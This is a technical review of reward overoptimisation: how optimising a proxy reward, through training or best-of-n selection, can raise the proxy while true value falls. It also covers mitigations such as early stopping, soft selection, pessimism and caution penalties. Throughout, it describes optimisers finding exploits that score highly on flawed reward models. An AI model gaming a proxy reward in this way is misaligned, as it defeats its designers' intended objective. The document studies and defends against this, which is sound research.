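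This check works only if the held-out examples have the right answers. A designer who trains a language model against a reward model can hold back some prompts, but if the same reward model scores the answers, the test only shows whether the high proxy value carries over to new prompts. An exploit that works on every prompt would pass. To find the peak in true value, the designer needs another way to judge the answers, such as careful ratings by experts, and the cost of such judgements is often the reason for using a proxy. Gao and colleagues could plot the peak in their experiments only because they used a second reward model to stand in for the true objective.

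Even with good held-out data, the first peak in performance may not be the best one. In some neural networks, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, which is called double descent. The least-squares formula can produce it too. Suppose that 100 directions of strength 1 contain only noise, while one direction of strength 0.01 has a true coefficient of 2, with σ²/n = 0.01 as before. The total error starts at 4.0 and rises to about 4.7 by t = 3, as the model fits the noise in the strong directions. It then falls to 1.8 at about t = 161, when the model has learned most of the weak direction, before rising slowly to 2.0. Stopping at the first rise would give more than twice the error of stopping at t = 161.

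### Proxies that leave something out

Overfitting decreases with more data, since the noise term in the formula is proportional to 1/n, but more data does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. With such a reward, true value can still rise at first and then fall, because the optimiser may run out of actions that raise the proxy without harming anything else, leaving only those that do harm.

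*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models a system that continuously changes the world to raise a proxy that omits some attributes. True value rises with every attribute, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, since the other two are harder to measure.

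Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each, for a true value of 17.6. If the system raises the first pair equally and lowers the second pair equally, true value peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It falls back to 17.6 when revenue and engagement reach 6.78, and to 14.1 under full optimisation, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. The proxy value rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

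Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the decline can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for every level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute and a constraint that never stops binding are enough to ensure this. Second, some attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. For any given level of true value, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute can fall below it, full optimisation is certain to leave true value at or below the given level. This holds for any proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, and for any method of optimising it.

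The second condition limits what the theorem implies for a particular system. Whether a proxy that omits something is dangerous depends on how bad the omitted thing can get. In the recommendation example, a floor of 0 caps the total loss at 3.5, which is bad but not unbounded.

In the model, a designer who knows only that the proxy value will rise gets the best guarantee by switching the system off immediately. This is because the system might begin by destroying a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so running it for any length of time could do harm.

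A better guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. The proxy must also consist of the most sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. Under these conditions, every efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true value, as long as the system stays close enough to where it started.

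In the recommendation example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). Revenue and engagement therefore start with a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for the starting point. The sensitivities become equal when all four attributes reach 5, which is the peak. Past that point, diversity and well-being are the ones worth raising.

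The designer can then stop the system, or write a new proxy and let it continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeating this gives steady improvement as long as the system changes the world only a little between revisions. But the designer has to know which attributes currently matter most, and so must already know part of the objective that the proxy replaces.

### Proxies that are almost right

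An obvious response is to build a proxy that leaves nothing out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate a proxy must be before full optimisation is safe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power drives the expected true value to its minimum, for any optimiser and any starting distribution.

In the first setting, the world has finitely many states, true and proxy values both lie between 0 and 1, and the designers can guarantee that the two agree on all but a small fraction of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the guarantee allows even one disagreement. One such proxy gives the worst state a value of 1 and copies the true values everywhere else. If people regard some states as perfect, and people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic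 proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and one other state.

In the second setting the world is continuous, and the designers guarantee that the proxy is rarely wrong by more than some tolerance. A catastrophic proxy exists however strict this guarantee is, because a proxy can follow the true value almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. The 2ε guarantee for full maximisation doesn't apply because it requires the error to be small for every action.

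The third setting extends the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Here the proxy includes every attribute that people care about and rises with each of them, but it may trade them off at the wrong rates. Consider a feasible state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, and let its true value be η. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then fully optimising some proxy of this kind leads to a true value of η or less. In the recommendation example, a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0 meets this condition. Its true value is 10, compared with 17.6 at the start, so optimising a proxy that includes all four attributes can still make the service much worse.

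Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that the ones in their proofs are not especially natural. Training is unlikely to produce by chance a proxy with a narrow spike at the worst possible state. The theorems also concern the limit of unlimited optimisation, so they don't establish what happens before that limit.

One of their examples can be used to show how true value changes as optimisation increases. An agent controls two railway switches and can leave them in any of four states, with true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which is a crash. The proxy gives the first three states their true values but gives the crash a value of 1. Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random, and optimisation with power k multiplies the probability of each state by e raised to k times its proxy value, after which the probabilities are rescaled to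 sum to 1. The expected true value is 0.5 without optimisation and 0.49 at k = 1, and it continues to fall towards 0 as k increases. Early stopping therefore cannot improve on choosing at random.

If each of the three safe states has 100 equally good variants, but there is still only one way to crash, the expected true value starts at 0.66, peaks at 0.86 at about k = 12, and falls to 0.36 by k = 50. The proxy is wrong about the same state in both versions, but stopping early helps only in the second, because crashes there are rare enough at the start for the agent to learn to prefer good states before it finds the bad one.

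Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that depend only on outcomes. They show that, under their assumptions, a highly capable agent needs an impractically detailed reward to avoid catastrophe. They also prove that, however little information about the true reward the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint does better than the best policy chosen without that information. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

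The proof uses a penalty to restrain the agent, and Marklund and colleagues name early stopping as another practical way to limit what an agent can do. But the theorem holds for a proxy chosen to suit the result. It does not establish that a given proxy has a useful range, as the four-state railway illustrates, or show how to find one.

### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of the decline and a rule for stopping before it starts. It covers agents that move between a finite number of states by choosing among a finite number of actions, and receive a reward at each step.

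A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The proxy and the true reward therefore each increase fastest in a fixed direction, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

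Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent on the proxy. If this path starts inside the polytope, it first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true value as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it can go no further in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true value.

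For example, suppose the proxy increases fastest to the north and the true reward increases fastest 40 degrees west of north. While the path runs north, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy value and 0.77 to the true value. The path then meets a wall that turns it 60 degrees east of north. Each further unit still adds 0.5 to the proxy value but reduces the true value by 0.17, because the path is now 100 degrees from the direction in which the true reward increases fastest.

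As optimisation continues, the path meets more faces, and the gain in proxy value per unit of distance never increases. The path also turns further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true value more likely. Both rewards are simple sums over the same frequencies, and in this account the decline comes from the limits on what a policy can do rather than from random or heavy-tailed errors.

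A small angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a decline in true reward less likely, but the decline can still be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a very large reward at a final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a modest reward for an intermediate goal, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate goal permanently. The best policies for the two rewards are therefore very different, even though the angle between the rewards is small.

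### How often the decline occurs

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small artificial environments. These were square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could fall off, branching trees, and environments of 2 to 512 states with random transitions. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the true reward. They blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward at each step.

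The experiments produced 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3 per cent figure describes this collection of environments and is not an estimate of the rate for real proxies. Nobody designed these rewards to capture anything or searched them for exploits. A carefully designed proxy might decline less often than a random blend, but a system with far more possible actions offers more opportunities for exploits. The result does show that the decline needs no special construction, although in about four out of five experiments full optimisation did no worse than stopping early.

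### A rule for stopping before the decline

The designer doesn't know the direction of the true reward but may be able to say that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use this bound to decide when to stop. Suppose a stretch of the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the path, at the full angle θ, so the angle between the true reward and the path is φ + θ. True value cannot fall on this stretch as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ.

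The designer can measure cos φ, because it equals the proxy value gained per unit of distance divided by the length, or norm, of the proxy's reward vector. If πᵢ is the policy after i steps, ηᵢ its point in the polytope and r the proxy's reward vector within the space the polytope occupies, the rule is to stop at the first i for which

$$\frac{U(\pi_{i+1}) - U(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert r \rVert$$

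This is the version in the paper's Corollary 1. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, so anyone who copied it would continue when the rule requires stopping.

In the compass example, a designer who knows that θ is at most 40 degrees has a threshold of sin 40° = 0.64. The gain is 1 on the northward stretch but falls to 0.5 along the wall, so training stops at the wall and avoids the decline. If the wall had turned the path by only 45 degrees, the gain would have been 0.71 and training would have continued safely, since true value would have risen by at least 0.09 per unit.

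Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance falls along the path, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true value of any policy on the path. The worst case covers every true reward of a fixed size within θ of the proxy. Steepest ascent meets this condition. If a training method doesn't meet it, the rule may stop training at a poor point, but it still prevents the decline in true value.

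The proof guarantees that steepest ascent from inside the polytope raises true value at first whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could not guarantee an initial gain without further assumptions, because their worst-case system could waste resources from the first moment. The period of guaranteed improvement may be short in practice. The analysis starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, which lies well inside the polytope, but a language model that has already learned to write gives almost no probability to most possible continuations, so it starts close to many faces.

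### What the rule costs

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline. It also stopped too soon in many cases, because it has to prevent a decline for every true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward in the compass example lay 40 degrees east of north instead of west, each unit along the wall would add 0.94 to the true value. The rule would still stop at the wall, because the designer can't tell the two cases apart.

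The table shows the true reward lost by stopping early rather than optimising fully. It covers only the training method that rewards the agent for acting randomly and gradually reduces that reward. The other method gave similar results.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
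| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The average loss ranged from about 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. In the random environments, at least half the runs lost almost nothing, and the average comes mostly from a minority of runs with large losses. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

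Much of this lost reward comes from the roughly 80 per cent of experiments in which true reward did not fall, but the rule often lost reward in the others too. For those others, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the reward lost by stopping. The line reaches zero at a fall of about 0.21, where 1 is the full range of true reward, so on average the rule gained reward only when full optimisation would have caused a fall of more than about a fifth of that range. Individual results varied widely around the line. These results support their recommendation to use the rule where avoiding a decline is essential, but a designer who cares about the average result in similar environments would usually do better without the rule.

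The protection disappears if the designer sets θ too low. Suppose the designer in the original compass example believes the angle is at most 25 degrees when it is 40. The threshold falls to 0.42, the gain of 0.5 along the wall now exceeds it, and training continues while true value falls. In the worst case, the result is as bad as full optimisation. Setting θ too high only stops training earlier than necessary, so a cautious designer will choose a large value and accept a larger loss.

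The experimenters could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had generated both, but in ordinary use the designer has to estimate it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on how the proxy was learned and from how much data, or on comparisons with an expensive but trustworthy source such as expert judgement. The first kind of estimate can miss the errors that matter, since a large set of ratings from people who share a blind spot would yield a small estimated angle.

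Measuring distance in the polytope is also difficult because it requires the frequency of every action in every state. In a large system, the designer can only approximate these frequencies by running the policy many times, which is slow and gives noisy estimates. For a language model, the states would include every partial text it might write.

A designer who can sometimes consult the true reward can also use the rule to decide when to do so. Karwowski and colleagues describe a variant that pauses at the threshold, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller angle θ, and then continues. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that each consultation improves the proxy and the angle eventually shrinks to zero. This resembles the repeated revision of the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and it avoids giving up the improvement that further training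 could bring. But a designer who can consult the true reward that often could also use it to test saved versions of the model during training, as with held-out data, and keep the best one without estimating an angle.

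## Choosing the best of a limited number of samples

Early stopping works only if training produces good versions of a system before bad ones. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it involves no training. It picks the highest-scoring of n independent samples from the reference distribution, and its only setting is n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that designers can add this step to almost any model.

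### What n controls

An output's position u in the proxy ranking is the fraction of samples from the reference distribution that score below it, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n returns an output below position u only if all n samples fall below u, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, nuⁿ⁻¹, is the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference distribution. This ratio is largest at the top, where it equals n, so best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely.

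The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from this ratio, because the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over these outputs is −1/n, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula is for continuous scores, which never tie. When scores can tie, it may overestimate the divergence. In the example of the ten thousand plans, the ten exploits have the same score, so the divergence cannot exceed 6.9 nats however many plans the agent samples, but the formula gives 8.2 nats at n = 10,000.

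An agent that samples n of those plans avoids all the exploits with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the best plan it finds is then worth 10n/(n + 1) on average. Otherwise it takes an exploit and gets −100. Its expected true value is therefore

$$0.999^n \cdot \frac{10n}{n+1} - 100\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

| Samples n | Chance of taking an exploit | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
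| 3 | 0.3% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.5 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | −59.6 |

True value peaks at n = 9. A tenth sample would improve the best ordinary plan by only 0.09 on average, but it adds about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 109. With 46 or more samples, the agent does worse than if it chose a plan at random.

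### Measuring the peak in language models

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score, setting the average for the unoptimised model to 0.

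If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL), and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues think α mainly reflects selection for noise (regressional Goodhart) and β mainly reflects the proxy's failures on unusual answers (extremal Goodhart).

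The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The curve returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. With the made-up values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.8 after about 147 samples and returns to zero after about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly relative to its peak, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

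Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain, and it is probably wrong for very small amounts of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true value. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may have no special significance.

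Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect on it.

The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on where its score peaked. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less because it started from a higher score.

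Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the model settle closer to that point, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

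They also calculated the effect of periodically replacing the reward model with a newly trained one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive, dividing training into k stages raises the final gold score by βd ln k. They did not test this prediction.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. So the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from another reward model, and does not capture the gold model's own errors about what people want.

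### How much data a larger search needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M). This growth is very slow, because squaring the number of comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 41 per cent.

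The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and ln M 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

Their theoretical model gives an upper limit on the gain in true value:

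$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given question. The limit stops rising once K exceeds about ln(pM). Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, this suggests increasing n at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, M.

But the theory explains only why the gains level off. The proxy in its proof equals the expected true value given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the true value on average. The decline in the experiments must come from reward models that estimate this expected value imperfectly.

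### Whether there is only one peak

A designer can find the best n much more easily if expected true value has only one peak as n increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem showing that, for certain methods with a single setting, expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once as the setting increases. In these methods, raising the setting shifts probability steadily towards outputs with higher proxy values. The ratio of an output's probability at a higher setting to its probability at a lower one must increase with proxy value, and so must the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with the setting. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that true value is bounded and non-negative.

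This gives four possible regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues identify from the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Regime | Among the lowest-scoring outputs, true value | Among the highest-scoring outputs, true value |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score |
| Reward hacking | Rises with the score | Falls with the score |
| "Reward grokking", a fall and then a rise | Falls with the score | Rises with the score |
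| Immediate decline | Falls with the score | Falls with the score |

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose an output has a true value of 1 if it lies between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the proxy ranking or above the 99.95th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value of best-of-n then rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.75 at n = 4, falls to 0.05 at n = 100, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 10,000. The proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

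The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true value has a single peak along the proxy ranking, as it does for the ten thousand plans. Without that assumption, a fall in true value at n = 100 does not show that a much larger n would be worse. A designer who looks only at the two ends of the ranking can also miss faults in the proxy that lie in the middle.

### Soft selection and a random number of samples

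Khalaf and colleagues study two variants of best-of-n. One of them, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is that output's score. When λ is 0, this is the same as taking a single random output. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" proposes Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. An output at position u in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, becomes (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)) times as likely as under the original model. No output therefore becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely, which is also the average number of samples. If scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same expected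 score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets the distribution that achieves this minimum, so a designer can approximate the effect of different penalties by changing μ, without retraining the model.

Soft selection works differently on raw scores and on percentiles. If an agent samples from the ten thousand plans and applies soft selection to raw scores with λ = 1, any exploit in the sample is at least e⁹⁰ times as likely to be picked as any ordinary plan, so softening the choice has no practical effect. On percentiles, the exploit scores only slightly higher than the best ordinary plans. With a very large sample and λ set to about 9.6, soft selection on percentiles gives an expected true value of 7.9, close to the 8.0 that best-of-n reaches with nine samples. In this example, soft selection on percentiles makes a large sample safe to use but does no better than best-of-n with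 a well-chosen small sample size.

### Finding the setting with true scores

To choose n, λ or μ, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. The designer collects a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, perhaps from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for regular use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true value. For best-of-n, this means solving

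$$\int_0^1 V(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where V(u) is the true value at position u. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly therefore shifts probability from outputs below that position to outputs above it, and at the peak the resulting gains and losses in true value cancel. For the ten thousand plans, the solution is n = 8.6, which HedgeTune would round to the correct answer of 9.

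The calibration outputs must include the failures that matter. If the designer calibrates on 500 randomly chosen plans, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is an exploit. If none is, HedgeTune would find no peak and recommend the largest available n.

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made true value equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where true value fell as the score rose. Under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, true value rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even when only the top 5 per cent of answers had the wrong scores, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true value than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. Because the researchers built the flaw into the proxy, the experiment shows that the methods work as designed but not how often real proxies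 have such a flaw.

In the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in training small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where true value fell at large n, choosing a smaller n for best-of-n or a smaller μ for Best-of-Poisson kept it at its peak, and soft selection with a suitable λ avoided the decline. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model throughout, and for these the best choice was to ignore the proxy.

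### Why a large n can fail in the worst case

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much harm a proxy's errors can do when the designer knows only their typical size, measured as the root mean square error ε over the reference distribution. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under that distribution, so the average size of the error on the output it returns is at most √n × ε. In the example of the ten thousand plans, ε is 6.3, so the limit at n = 10 is 20, though the actual average error is 2.

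A small n has a different cost, which is that the sample may contain no good output. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better policy and write C for the average probability ratio between that policy and the reference distribution, weighted by the better policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). They prove that best-of-n cannot do better than this in the worst case, whereas the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. If the proxy became 1,000 times more accurate, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n would shrink only 100-fold.

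In some constructed problems, the shortfall of best-of-n does grow like √n × ε. But not every proxy fails at large n. With independent normal errors, for example, more optimisation keeps raising true value. Best-of-n also comes close to the best possible guarantee if the better policy never makes any single output much more likely than the reference distribution does.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of optimisation. It works in four steps:

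1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Find a cutoff c such that the weights max(0, (U − c)/β) average 1 over the sample, where U is the proxy value and β is a setting that controls caution.
3. Draw a second batch of outputs and accept each in turn with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra random output if none is accepted.

A larger β gives a lower cutoff and more even weights. The method approximates a policy that maximises the proxy value minus a penalty on large probability ratios. Drawing more samples improves the approximation but doesn't increase the optimisation pressure.

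With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, but that β depends on C and ε, which the designer may not know. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds as n grows, although performance can decline if it starts above the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's did not fall.

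### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative because it penalises every departure from the reference distribution, even where the proxy is right. They note that it had struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their own method, caution, instead lowers the scores of particular answers.

A reward model converts an answer into a list of internal numbers before giving it a score. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network on typical answers to predict those numbers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest corrected score.

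They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K and two harder sets of problems. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers at its best n, then at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
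| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and removed most of the later decline. The paper claims a 15.5 per cent improvement, but this is a relative gain that compares caution at its peak with the reward model at 512 samples. With 512 samples for both, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. The paper also says that accuracy under caution rises steadily with the number of samples, but its results show a fall of 1.5 percentage points from the peak.

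On the two harder sets, the reward model was so unreliable that using the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar answer, did better than any score that included the reward model. The penalty may also have helped by favouring answers in the required format. In one example, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, incorrect answer that ignored the format, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking.

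Making the second network more accurate reduced the benefit, because it then predicted unfamiliar answers well too. The method also has no obvious way to detect an exploit that looks like a typical answer.

### Selecting a robot's next movements

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A separate simulator, the verifier, predicted what each sequence would do and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced one of three errors into the verifier: noise in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly.

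Across all 60 tasks and the three errors, choosing the best of 75 samples still helped slightly. The share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 43.8 per cent with one sample to 47.0 per cent with 75, and the share with a safety violation fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an accurate verifier, the shares were 49.8 and 4.5 per cent. On some tasks, though, results got much worse. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50 per cent with 5 samples to 10 per cent with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this example because it showed the effect strongly, and the figures come from only ten attempts at each number of samples.

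With position noise, the verifier wrongly classified the chosen movement as safe in 95 decisions with 5 samples and in 161 with 75 samples. This version of the selection rule already rejected every movement with a predicted violation, so a filter based on the verifier's own predictions could not have removed these mistakes.

Soft selection reduced the harm modestly. The table gives safe completion followed by violations, with 75 samples in both columns.

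| Error in the verifier | Best-of-n | Best soft selection tested |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so its margin of error is a few percentage points, about the size of the improvement. Khattar and colleagues also tuned the softness on the same tasks they used to measure the improvement, so a designer should expect smaller gains on new tasks.

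They also tried correcting the score by changing the weights on safety and progress. On held-out tasks where the simulated arm responded too strongly, this raised safe completion only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent. Where the arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both safety and completion worse.

### Lowering n or correcting the score

Lowering n can at most reach the existing proxy's peak, whereas a better proxy can raise the peak. The next table shows what would happen to the ten thousand plans if a designer detected some of the exploits and gave them their true, low scores.

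| Exploits left undetected | Best n | Expected true value at the best n | Expected true value at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 29 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

Detecting half the exploits raises the peak only a little, but choosing too large an n then does much less harm. The designer should still limit n, because even one remaining exploit will ruin a large enough search.

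A limit on n also helps against exploits that nobody has identified, because no exploit can become more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Correcting the score, by contrast, requires some idea of where the proxy goes wrong. Caution depends on errors being concentrated among unfamiliar answers, and the new weights for the robot helped only when they suited the verifier's particular error.

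A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This approach relies on the models making different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, but Yu and colleagues cite work that found ensembles do not eliminate it.

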